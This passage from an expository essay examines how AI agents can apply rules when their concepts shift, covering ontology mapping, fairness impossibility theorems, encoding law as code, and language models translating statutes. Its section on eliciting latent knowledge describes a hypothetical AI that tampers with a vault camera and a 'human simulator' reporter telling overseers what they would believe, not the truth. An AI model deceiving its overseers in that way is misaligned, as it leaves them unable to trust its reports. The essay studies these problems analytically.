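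De Blanc tested this on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, φ matches the two ends with the old ends, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It splits the middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end is therefore worth 1 and every other position 0, as most people would expect.

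This success depends partly on the goal, because the ends of the corridor have distinctive sensor readings. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but by his own figures the middle of the five positions comes back as itself only 28% of the time. Suppose the agent had instead been ordered to avoid the third position from the left. His map would assign the full penalty to the new fourth position and about half of it to the new third. In the old corridor, the forbidden position was both third from the left and next to the right end, and the structure of the two models cannot determine which of these mattered to the person giving the order.

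De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

### Paving, turf and seeded soil

Suppose the city orders the delivery robot to keep off the lawn. The robot's old model divides ground into "path," with a value of 0, and "lawn," with a value of −1. An update replaces these categories with "paving," "turf" and "seeded soil." The robot rolls over seeded soil as easily as over a path, but its wheels ruin the seedlings as they would a lawn.

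If the robot measures only speed and wheel slip, the old category "path" correctly predicts everything it will measure on seeded soil. De Blanc's criterion then favors a map from seeded soil to path, which gives seeded soil a value of 0, and the robot drives across the new grass. The search worked as designed and preserved all the old model's predictions, but none of them covered damage to the ground, which the city made the rule to prevent.

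A rear-facing camera that detects ruts would help only partly. Seeded soil would then resemble path in some readings and lawn in others, and the map might split it between them. With an even split, its value would be −0.5, so the robot would treat crossing it as half an offense, which doesn't exist under the city's rule, and would cross whenever the detour carried a larger penalty. Someone has to decide whether ground that will soon be lawn already counts as lawn, and Fuller would have asked what the rule was for. De Blanc's map can reflect that purpose only as far as the old model happened to predict the things the purpose concerns.

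### Finding the map inside a trained system

De Blanc assumed that someone could write both models down. When an agent has learned its model from data, people have to discover how its categories correspond to theirs, a problem alignment researchers call ontology identification. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the term for a simplified case in which an AI system predicts by probabilistic inference and its model corresponds in some way to the human one. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of that work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between the two models.

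Their illustration is a hypothetical vault that guards a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system's internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. Its developers therefore add a component called a reporter and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

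Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the system's own representation into human terms. For example, if the system records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so the training data cannot favor the translator. If people sometimes make mistakes, the data favor the simulator, because it reproduces them.

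A park inspector could have the same problem. If she asks the robot whether it crossed any lawn last night, a human simulator will give the answer she would have reached by watching the robot's video, in which seeded soil looks like bare ground.

Christiano and colleagues tried to favor translators over simulators by penalizing reporters for features they expected simulators to have. A penalty on complexity eventually fails because a translator grows more complex as the AI's model gets larger, until it is more complex than a simulator, even though a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. They were more hopeful about a penalty on computation time, since a translator can reuse inferences the AI has already made, but they could still describe cases where it fails.

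Christiano and colleagues thought it unlikely that an AI system would replace everyday objects with some deeper physics, as in de Blanc's quantum example. They worried most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the system's model match no concept a person would recognize. They rejected any training strategy if they could describe one plausible system that would defeat it. Their counterexamples therefore show that training on easy questions does not guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often it would produce a dishonest one. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

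### When translation is guaranteed

There is also reason to expect that different learners will often arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out the likely meanings beforehand. They then prove exactly when one agent can be certain of expressing its concept in terms of another's.

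Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains how the parts are related with a latent variable, a quantity the agent doesn't observe directly. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of observations. It also assumes that each agent's latent variable "mediates" between the parts, meaning that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from looking at X₁.

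Alice's latent is "redundant" if X₁ and X₂ are each enough to determine it on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it is both mediating and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. Any sizable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of distant chunks are unrelated.

If Alice's latent is natural, any mediating latent Bob uses determines it. Because Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, it must contain all the information they share. That includes Alice's latent, because she can work it out from either part alone. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent is redundant, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone. Bob could use either one as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two.

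The theorem allows for small errors. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The result is usually the same for both batches, so it is approximately redundant. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

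These results are encouraging for a rule whose key term works like "temperature." "Lawn" is harder, because the park's gardeners predict what a patch of ground will look like next month and the robot may make no such prediction. If so, they don't meet the requirement that they agree about the relevant observations. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, and where one does exist, the theorem guarantees only that a translation is possible. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the worry about human simulators, since a correct translation may exist even though training selects a reporter that doesn't use it.

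Agreeing on predictions helps even less with the word "fair." A landlord and her agent could agree exactly on how likely each applicant is to pay and still disagree about whom it would be fair to reject.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

Researchers made this disagreement precise in response to a dispute about COMPAS, criminal sentencing software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these findings were compatible. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.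 When reoffending rates differ between groups, equally reliable ratings must lead to unequal error rates.

Her argument applies equally to an agent that flags rental applicants who it predicts will miss payments. It uses four quantities for each group of applicants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who will miss payments.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who will in fact miss payments.
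- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of those who will miss payments whom the agent fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of reliable applicants whom the agent wrongly flags.

In a group of N applicants, pN will miss payments, and the agent correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Correct flags make up a fraction PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of reliable applicants, (1 − p)N, gives:

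FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the agent never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in A and 200 in B will miss payments. Both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss payments | 500 | 200 |
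| Reliable | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged applicants are equally likely to miss payments in both groups, and the agent catches the same share of people who will miss payments in each. Yet the agent is four times as likely to wrongly flag a reliable applicant in group A as one in group B.

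The landlord can remove this difference only by giving up something else. If she lowers group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keeps PPV at 0.8, the agent will catch only 100 of the 500 people in group A who will miss payments. She could instead raise group B's false-positive rate to 20%. The agent would then wrongly flag 160 reliable people in group B instead of 40, only half of its flags in that group would be correct, and nobody in group A would be better off. Chouldechova found a similar tradeoff in the COMPAS data. To equalize false-positive rates while keeping ratings equally reliable, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that letting the reliability of ratings differ between groups may be preferable, at least in some cases.

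Replacing flags with probabilities doesn't avoid the landlord's problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They require scores to be calibrated within each group, so that of the people in either group who score 0.3, 30% will miss payments. They also require that people who will miss payments have the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't miss payments do too.

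Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people in it who will miss payments. Let x be the average score of reliable applicants and y the average score of the others. For group A, 500x + 500y = 500, and for group B, 800x + 200y = 200. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the agent must predict everyone's behavior perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result doesn't depend on the scoring method, so it also applies to a human landlord.

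If a formal ontology defines "fair" as meeting all these conditions at once, a screening agent therefore can't comply in ordinary circumstances, so whoever writes the definition has to choose among the conditions. Philosophers who call fairness a contested concept expect people to keep disagreeing about that choice. The theorems show that no system, however well designed, can fully satisfy every side.

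The theorems do not show that all the measures are equally good, legally or morally. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

She also warns that the base rates themselves may be wrong, because the data include only the offenders the police identify. If the police catch members of one group more often, fairness tests that rely on these records may mislead. In tenant screening, the base rate depends on what counts as a missed payment. A tenant who legally withholds rent over a broken boiler may look the same in the ledger as one who had no legal reason not to pay.

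### Why European courts have not fixed a measure

A legislature or a court could make the choice that mathematics leaves open. American agencies did something like this for employment in 1978, when they published the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. If every flag leads to a rejection, the agent accepts 50% of group A and 80% of group B. The ratio is 62.5%, so the agent would fail this test if it applied to housing.

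Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European Union law has deliberately avoided such a fixed measure. A person who claims indirect discrimination must show that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage." The European Court of Justice usually describes the required disparity in phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" and seldom gives a percentage. In one case it found discrimination where women made up 80% of the people affected. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably be far too low. In the tenancy example, group A accounts for 71% of all flags, between these two figures. The Court may also accept a smaller disparity if it has persisted for a long time.

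Judges also decide whom to compare. The Court once rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the rule in dispute applied to the whole of Germany. In another case, it needed no statistics to see that a German rule disadvantaged women, because the rule favored job applicants who had done military service, which only men had to do. Even if a disparity is proven, the defendant can still argue that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means.

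Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and consider it a strength of the law. They argue that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to decide what disparity is acceptable, so developers should not set the threshold on their own. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that the Court's reasoning and the technical measures both rest on value judgments that are often implicit. But the resistance to a fixed measure comes from how EU law now works, and legislators could change it. Wachter and colleagues also concede that such a flexible approach can turn into "runaway subjectivity," which would let a company choose whichever measure makes its system look best.

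To prevent this, they propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard form of statistical evidence. It compares a protected group's share of the people who lose out with its share of the people who benefit, among people who are alike in some relevant way. They illustrate it with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The apparent bias disappeared when researchers compared men and women within each department, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

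A screening agent could calculate the same kind of figure for applicants with similar incomes, and the gap between groups A and B might shrink or disappear. The calculation can't show whether income is a legitimate basis for comparison, so Wachter and colleagues would have the agent produce the figures and a court decide that question.

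## Attempts to write law in a shared formal vocabulary

Wachter and colleagues want software to produce the figures and people to judge what they mean. Most attempts to write law as code have divided the work in a similar way. Since the early 1980s, researchers have translated statutes on citizenship, data protection, taxes and benefits into formal rules that a computer can apply. If the rules could also fix what their terms mean, an AI agent would have little left to interpret. So far, each project has left some basic terms undefined and relied on a person to decide whether they apply.

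### One clause of the British Nationality Act

In 1983, a group at Imperial College London set out to turn the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program. They chose this act because it consists largely of definitions and courts had not yet built up case law on it. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in two months, without expert legal help.

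Under section 1(1), a child born in the United Kingdom once the act is in force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled in the country. The group used Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. In the same notation as vehicle(x), their encoding is roughly this:

```
acquires_citizenship(x, y) if
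    born_in_UK(x) and born_on(x, y)
    and on_or_after(y, commencement)
    and qualifying_parent(x, y)

qualifying_parent(x, y) if parent(z, x) and citizen(z, y)
qualifying_parent(x, y) if parent(z, x) and settled_in_UK(z, y)
```

Here x is the child, y is the date of birth and z is a parent. The program works backwards from a question. To determine whether a boy named Peter was a citizen on January 16, 1984, it finds a rule that would make him a citizen and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions. If it has no rule or stored fact for a condition, it prompts the user. In the published example, the user enters Peter's place and date of birth, names William as his father and answers several questions about William's status. The program then confirms that Peter was a citizen and can display the rules it used.

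Even the word "parent" was hard to formalize. The group first defined a parent as a father or a mother. But under section 50(9) a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents later marry. Whether a man counts as a parent therefore depends on the date, so the group had to change every rule that contained the word. An agent that relied on the everyday concept of a father would misapply the act without detecting the error.

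The word "not" was harder to encode. Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, which is safe only when the rules and data cover every way the statement could be true. This suits most exceptions, since someone who can't be shown to fall under an exception normally doesn't. But the act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If both parents are unknown, a naive encoding treats the baby as having no qualifying parent and wrongly denies it citizenship. Sergot and colleagues rewrote the rule so that the presumption fails only once both parents have been identified and neither qualifies.

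The work also exposed a gap in the act. If a foundling's parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is a citizen. The act doesn't provide for this, and its drafters don't seem to have anticipated it.

Sergot and colleagues left vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. Their program assumes that these conditions hold and gives a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They treated official discretion similarly. One clause lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month period to six years in special circumstances, so they wrote a separate rule that applies only if the Secretary of State decides to apply it. The program can work out the consequences of that decision but has no rule for making it.

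### The park rule as a program

The same method works for the park sign. In the first of Janeček and Sartor's two arrangements, the program contains only the rule prohibited(x) if vehicle(x), so one officer can let in a boy on a bicycle and a stricter one can turn him away.

In the second arrangement, an engineer has added vehicle(x) if bicycle(x). The officer could now let Tom in only by entering something false.

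The engineer could write an exception:

```
vehicle(x) if bicycle(x) and not childs_bicycle(x)
```

This lets Tom in, but somebody must now define a child's bicycle. If the test is wheel size, an adult on a folding bike may also get in. If it is the rider's age, the engineer has to choose an age. Each refinement makes the officer's question more factual but requires the engineer to make another choice about people she will never meet.

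The delivery robot fares differently. Suppose the engineer has listed bicycles, cars and trucks as vehicles, but nothing like the robot. A program that treats whatever it can't prove as false will conclude that the robot is not a vehicle and let it in. It does so because the engineer didn't think of delivery robots, not because anyone decided they belong in the park. Sergot and colleagues warned against treating a list as complete unless the law sets out every case, and Waismann argued in his account of open texture that nobody can foresee every case.

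### What a legal ontology adds

A program's rules presuppose a set of categories, which may not be written down anywhere, and a formal ontology states them explicitly. *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* (Bench-Capon and Visser, 1997) compares an ontology to a database schema, which determines what questions a user can ask and what terms the answers use.

They also identify two places where open texture remains. A definition may be incomplete, as when a statute gives some sufficient conditions for being a vehicle but not all of them. Or a definition may be complete but rest on basic terms that the system doesn't define. The nationality program has only the second problem. Its definitions are complete for the computer's purposes, but two users can still give different answers about the same person's character.

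Later projects tried to define categories that many legal systems could share. The best known is LKIF Core, which Rinke Hoekstra, Joost Breuker and colleagues published in 2007 as part of a European effort to let legal software exchange knowledge. It defines general concepts such as norm, obligation, permission, action and role in OWL, a standard language for ontologies on the web. An engineer can add "delivery robot" or "park keeper" but has to decide where each belongs. LKIF Core also includes the concept of a prohibition, but that concept is not enough to determine whether a particular sign prohibits a particular machine.

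### Data protection law in 966 formulas

Encoding the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was a much larger test of the idea. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) describes an encoding with three layers. One layer marks up the regulation's text so that software can locate each article and paragraph. Another is PrOnto, an ontology of concepts such as "controller" (the organization that decides how to use personal data) and "processor" (a firm that handles data for the controller). The top layer consists of rules written in LegalRuleML, a format that links each rule to the text it came from.

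Robaldo wrote most of the rules himself in about four months, using a purpose-built editor. There are 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules, which define when one thing counts as another. For example, the PrOnto ontology classifies the processing of personal data as either lawful or not, and the constitutive rules supply the conditions for lawfulness, which the ontology doesn't contain.

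The encoding handles nested exceptions well. In general, processing someone's data is lawful if that person consents. For online services offered to children, the child's own consent counts only from the age of 16, and member states may lower this to as little as 13. In simplified form:

```
lawful(p) if consent(p) and not exception(p)
exception(p) if age_of_subject(p) < minimum_age(p)
minimum_age(p) = 16, unless national law sets another age
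```

Robaldo and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which France lowers the age at which a child can consent alone from 16 to 14. An engineer would add one rule for France and leave the rest unchanged. A 15-year-old's consent would then be enough to make the processing lawful in France, while a parent would also have to agree in a country that has kept 16.

Other provisions are harder to formalize. Under Article 17(2), a controller that must erase personal data it has published must also take reasonable steps to inform others who hold copies. The formula for this duty applies the predicate "reasonable" to the act of informing them. No rule in the knowledge base defines that predicate, and Robaldo and colleagues leave it to legal authorities to interpret when it is true.

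A shared formal vocabulary can record rival interpretations of a rule. The GDPR obliges a processor to report a personal data breach without undue delay, while a standard for cloud services requires prompt notice of any unauthorized access. Whether following the standard also satisfies the law depends partly on whether every unauthorized access is a data breach. Robaldo and colleagues invented three court rulings on this question. An Italian court holds that it is. A Spanish court holds that it is only if a breach of security caused the access. A French court agrees with the Italian one but makes an exception for security tests. The knowledge base can hold all three readings and mark them as mutually exclusive, so that no system uses them together.

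An agent that loads the knowledge base would still have to know which court's reading binds it. The knowledge base also includes some readings without marking them as open to dispute. For example, Robaldo and colleagues included a rule that "promptly" implies "without undue delay," which is plausible but still an interpretation of two legal texts. In a thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Frank converted the knowledge base into rules that regulators could use to check companies' descriptions of their own practices. Any such check relies on the encoders' interpretations, whether or not the regulator shares them.

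### Where law is already arithmetic

Tax and benefit law looks more promising because much of it sets out how officials should calculate an amount. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for such laws. A programmer and a lawyer work together, placing the code that translates each passage of the statute next to that passage.

Catala's design follows the way legislators draft, with a general rule first and exceptions afterwards. A quantity can have several definitions, each with a condition for when it applies. If two definitions both apply, the program uses the one its authors gave priority. Logicians call this prioritized default logic.

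*Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) uses section 121 of the US tax code as an example. Homeowners who sell at a profit can leave the gain out of their taxable income if they owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. The usual limit is $250,000, but many married couples who file jointly get $500,000. A program can store the first figure as the default and the second as an exception. On a gain of $300,000, a single seller who qualifies owes tax on $50,000, while a couple who qualifies for the higher limit owes no tax on it.

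The program can add up months and apply the right limit without any dispute about meaning, but it can't determine whether someone who spends weekdays in a city apartment and weekends in a country house used the country house as her principal residence. Somebody has to decide that before the calculation starts, and with these figures the decision affects the tax on up to $250,000.

Formal methods can give strong assurance about the calculation itself. Merigoux and colleagues proved that the core steps of their compiler, which turns Catala code into other programming languages, preserve the code's meaning. They also encoded French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. But the proof starts from the Catala code, so it can't show that the code matches the statute. Sergot and colleagues had made the same point about their own rules, which they compared to mathematical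 axioms. A mathematician can prove theorems from axioms but can't justify the axioms themselves as rigorously.

COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an independent assessment of the language, adds that officials may come to rely on the code as if it were the law, even though the people who write it usually have no legal power to decide what a statute means. The assessment objects to Catala's stated goal of "semantic equivalence" with the law, because a provision's meaning also depends on court rulings and fundamental rights that its text doesn't contain. If a court changes its interpretation of a provision, someone has to update the code.

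COHUBICOL classes Catala as a research project, though one with considerable momentum. A related system, Mlang, came closer to everyday use. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2021), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, describe it as a set of tools for the program that computes French income tax, and report that the tax authority was officially adopting it. They built Mlang by reverse-engineering the authority's existing software and checked it against the authority's private tests. This is good evidence that Mlang computes what the tax authority computes, but if the authority had misread the tax code, Mlang would reproduce the mistake.

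### What to do when a definition runs out

Tax programs can leave a few hard terms to an official, but an agent in a park or a rental office encounters such terms constantly. Researchers have proposed several ways for a system to reason about them. Bench-Capon and Visser show that the proposals differ mainly in what happens when no definition settles a case.

The nationality program treats its definitions as complete, so if no rule makes something a vehicle, it isn't one. In 1989, Uri Schild proposed dropping that assumption. In his approach, the rules give sufficient conditions for a term to apply, and the status of anything that meets none of them is left open. He later added sufficient conditions for a term not to apply. If the rules establish only that a car is a vehicle and a stroller isn't, such a system gives no answer about the delivery robot. This reflects the uncertainty better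 than the park program's accidental permission, but the robot still has to choose which way to go at the gate.

Other systems allow the two sets of conditions to overlap. The robot might count as a vehicle because it has wheels and a motor, and as a non-vehicle because it carries nobody. Logicians call such rules defeasible, meaning that each one supports its conclusion unless a stronger one defeats it. The system then needs a way to rank them, such as the legal maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one. This would favor a law on delivery robots over a general law on vehicles. But the maxim doesn't help when neither rule is more specific, as with the rule about wheels and motors and the rule about carrying people.

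Jaap Hage's reason-based logic instead represents such conditions as reasons and includes a relation for when one reason outweighs another. Several weaker reasons can together outweigh a stronger one, and reasons can also support the claim that one reason outweighs another. This resembles legal argument more closely than a list of definitions does, but somebody still has to supply the first judgments about weight.

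### Reasoning from earlier cases

Courts usually settle open-textured terms case by case, so other researchers have built systems that start from past decisions. The most influential is HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described in a 1990 book on arguments about trade secrets. HYPO compares cases along dimensions, and a case's position on each dimension affects how strongly that dimension favors one side. One dimension is the number of outsiders a company told its secret, and the company's case gets weaker as that number rises.

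Suppose a company won its trade secret case although it had told ten outsiders the secret. Other things being equal, that precedent fully supports a later company that told five, but gives weaker support to one that told twelve. HYPO arranges past cases by how well they match the new one, without adding the dimensions up into a score, and leaves some of them unranked.

The park could use similar dimensions, such as weight and speed. If a court had upheld a fine for riding a cargo cart that weighed 60 pounds and moved at 8 miles an hour, a heavier and faster robot would be an even clearer violation. But the precedent wouldn't settle the case of a robot that weighs 80 pounds and moves at 4 miles an hour, which is worse on weight and better on speed. The comparison also leaves out the robot's most unusual feature, that nobody is riding it, unless an engineer has made that a dimension.

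In the 1990s, Ashley and Vincent Aleven developed CATO, a program that taught law students to argue from cases. It replaced dimensions with simpler factors, each of which is present or absent and favors one side, and grouped these under broader legal issues. Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus later used such factors to predict who would win. In all these systems, someone must choose the factors before any reasoning from precedent can begin, and that choice is a judgment about what matters.

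Researchers can also estimate weights from past decisions. Bench-Capon and Visser cite a statistical study of "suitable employment" in Dutch unemployment law. In the resulting formula, each circumstance of a job offer has a weight, and the job counts as suitable if the total exceeds a threshold. A long series of rulings had already settled most of the boundary between suitable and unsuitable jobs, which probably explains why a formula could describe it. There is no comparable series of rulings yet on delivery robots in parks.

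### Two arguments about Tom's bicycle

None of these methods represents the interpretive canons that lawyers use to argue about words. Janeček and Sartor show how a system can do so by treating each canon as a defeasible rule. They work through a dispute between Tom and the park officer, in which each side builds an argument of the same form:

| Step | The officer | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Canon | Read a word in the way that fits ordinary language | Read a word in the way that fits the rule's purpose |
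| Premise | In ordinary language, "vehicle" covers bicycles | Leaving out children's bicycles fits the purpose of the rule |
| Interpretation | "Vehicle" includes bicycles | "Vehicle" excludes children's bicycles |
| Classification | Tom's bicycle is a vehicle | Tom's bicycle is not a vehicle |
| Result | The rule keeps Tom out | The rule doesn't apply to him |

The two interpretations are incompatible, so each is a potential attack on the other in the argument graph. An argument cannot attack a stronger one. An argument is "in" if no "in" argument attacks it, and "out" otherwise.

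Janeček and Sartor assume that the argument from purpose is stronger here. The officer's interpretation therefore can't attack Tom's, and nothing else does, so Tom's is in. Tom's interpretation does attack the officer's, so hers is out, along with every later step that depends on it, including the conclusion that his bicycle is a vehicle. The officer has failed to show that the sign applies to Tom.

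If ordinary language were the stronger consideration, the same definitions would put the officer's argument in and Tom's out. If neither were stronger, each argument would attack the other. Either could then be in if the other was out, so the graph would not determine the outcome.

The outcome therefore depends on the ranking of the canons, which is close to what Hart and Fuller disagreed about. A system can include further arguments about the ranking, for example that purpose usually prevails over ordinary language, but these arguments need support too. Tom's premise, too, is true only if children's bicycles don't disturb the peace and safety that the rule is supposed to protect, and the graph takes this as an input.

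The graph improves on the engineer's single rule by keeping the rejected interpretation on record. A court reviewing a robot's decision could see both interpretations the robot evaluated and the ranking it used to choose between them. If the court disagreed with the ranking, the developer could change it without changing the other steps.

### A formal ontology of values

Ranking one canon or principle above another is a value judgment. Christoph Benzmüller, David Fuenmayor and Bertram Lomfeld tried to formalize such judgments in *Modelling Value-Oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, which is probably the closest thing to a formal treatment of justice in this literature. The paper uses a theory by Lomfeld that starts from two pairs of opposing basic values: freedom and security, and utility and equality. Eight more specific legal principles, including fairness, reliance and responsibility,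 fall between these values.

They tested the system on American disputes about animals. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), one man was chasing a fox with his hounds when another killed it and carried it off. The court held that pursuit alone had not made the fox the hunter's property, partly because a looser rule would have led to endless quarrels. In the formal version, legal stability outweighs the hunter's will to have the animal. In *Conti v. ASPCA* (1974), a parrot escaped from an animal welfare society, which took it back from the man who had found it. The man sued to recover the parrot, but the court let the society keep it. Because the parrot was domesticated, other principles applied, such as the owner's responsibility for it.

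The researchers entered the facts, the principles each outcome would promote and the ranking of those principles for each kind of case. Automated theorem provers could then check that the courts' decisions followed from these premises, and other tools could check the premises for contradictions. This is useful because a lawyer who accepts the ranking can't consistently reject the decision.

But the rankings came from the researchers' reading of the judgments. A judge in 1805 could not have derived from the formal system that stability mattered more than the hunter's efforts. "Fairness" works here as "reasonable" does in the encoding of the GDPR. It has defined relations to the other terms, and the system can derive consequences once someone states that a decision promotes it. A landlord's agent that loaded this ontology would still need another way to determine whether rejecting a particular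 applicant was fair.

### Language models as translators

All these encodings took expert labor, but a language model can now draft one in minutes. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn data breach notification laws from 13 American states into Python code. Nearly all the code compiled. The model found most of the attributes attached to each provision and added few false ones. It did better when it wrote code than when it filled in a conventional data format, particularly at preserving nested provisions and cross-references.

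These scores measure how well the code captures a statute's structure. Results are weaker when researchers use the code to decide cases. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had several models translate legal reasoning problems into input for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. When the code failed to run, the model received the error message and a chance to fix the code. Claude, Anthropic's model, ended up with no invalid code, but 25.5% of its classifications were wrong even though their premises had passed a check for contradictions.

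*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a small-scale example of how hard this kind of error is to notice. A model from January 2024 translated four rules into Wolfram Language, a programming language with a large library of built-in functions. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. In a warm-up exercise, the model had called a nonexistent function for validating licenses, but that mistake was easy to catch because the code didn't run.

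One of the three faulty translations concerned a satellite and the International Space Station. The model measured the distance between them with a built-in function that ignores altitude, so it returns zero meters for two points 400 kilometers apart if one is directly above the other. The function treats positions as points on a map, but the rule was about objects in orbit. The error would have been easy to miss when reading the code, because the meaning of "distance" is rarely disputed and the word appeared where a reader would expect it.

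The fourth translation worked, but it merged a definition into the duty that used it. Robaldo and colleagues kept definitions and duties apart, which makes it easier to change one without rewriting the other. When a model merges them, a later reader may not realize that a disputed term was defined.

*Implementing Computational Law* recommends that models draft the code and people test it on cases until it gives the right answers. It also predicts that newer models will translate better, which seems likely given how much models have improved since January 2024. Testing suits tax law, where an accountant can work out the correct amount by hand. To test a rule that requires "reasonable steps," a person needs to know which steps are reasonable, and if the law hasn't settled this, a better model can't find the answer in the text.

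### What the formal text leaves undefined

Suppose a city encodes a tenant-screening law for agents like the landlord's. Landlords may not count an eviction case that the tenant won or that is more than five years old. They may charge an application fee up to a fixed limit, with an exception for people on housing benefits, and they must treat all applicants fairly.

Much of this can be specified completely. A program can subtract dates, apply the fee limit and give the exception priority over the general rule. It can also store a definition of "eviction case" that separates tenants who won from tenants who lost. If the city publishes the code, two agents from different companies that run it correctly will reach the same result from the same inputs, and an auditor can trace that result to a particular line of the law. (Two engineers who encoded the law separately might not have written the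 same rules.)

The duty to treat applicants fairly would probably become an undefined predicate, fair(x). The city could define it as one of the statistical measures that Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. analyzed, but that would take one side of a dispute and turn a standard into a rule. If the city leaves it undefined, each agent will supply a definition from its own model, and a system that checks the agent's actions against the code will also need a definition that the code doesn't provide.

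Even the definition of a case that the tenant won depends on the word "won", which nobody has defined. Many landlords and tenants settle before trial. If a tenant agrees to leave by the end of the month and the landlord drops the case in return, the court record may show only a dismissal, and someone still has to decide whether the tenant won.

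## Enforcing a formal vocabulary on a running agent

An agent that screens tenants must decide whether the dismissed case counts as "won" before it can finish the file, even if nobody has defined the term. Engineers can hold such an agent to encoded law with a run-time checker, a program that inspects each action the agent proposes and blocks the ones that break the rules. The checker relies on facts about the case that a person or program must supply.

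### From a sensor reading to a refusal

The delivery robot's cameras and satellite receiver produce numbers, which perception software turns into predicates such as vehicle(robot). The robot's planner then proposes an action, such as following route 12. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, tests the proposal against the encoded law. The robot drives the route if the law permits it; otherwise, the planner has to propose another.

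The park rule might look like this:

```
forbidden(x, r) if and only if vehicle(x) and crosses_park(r)
```

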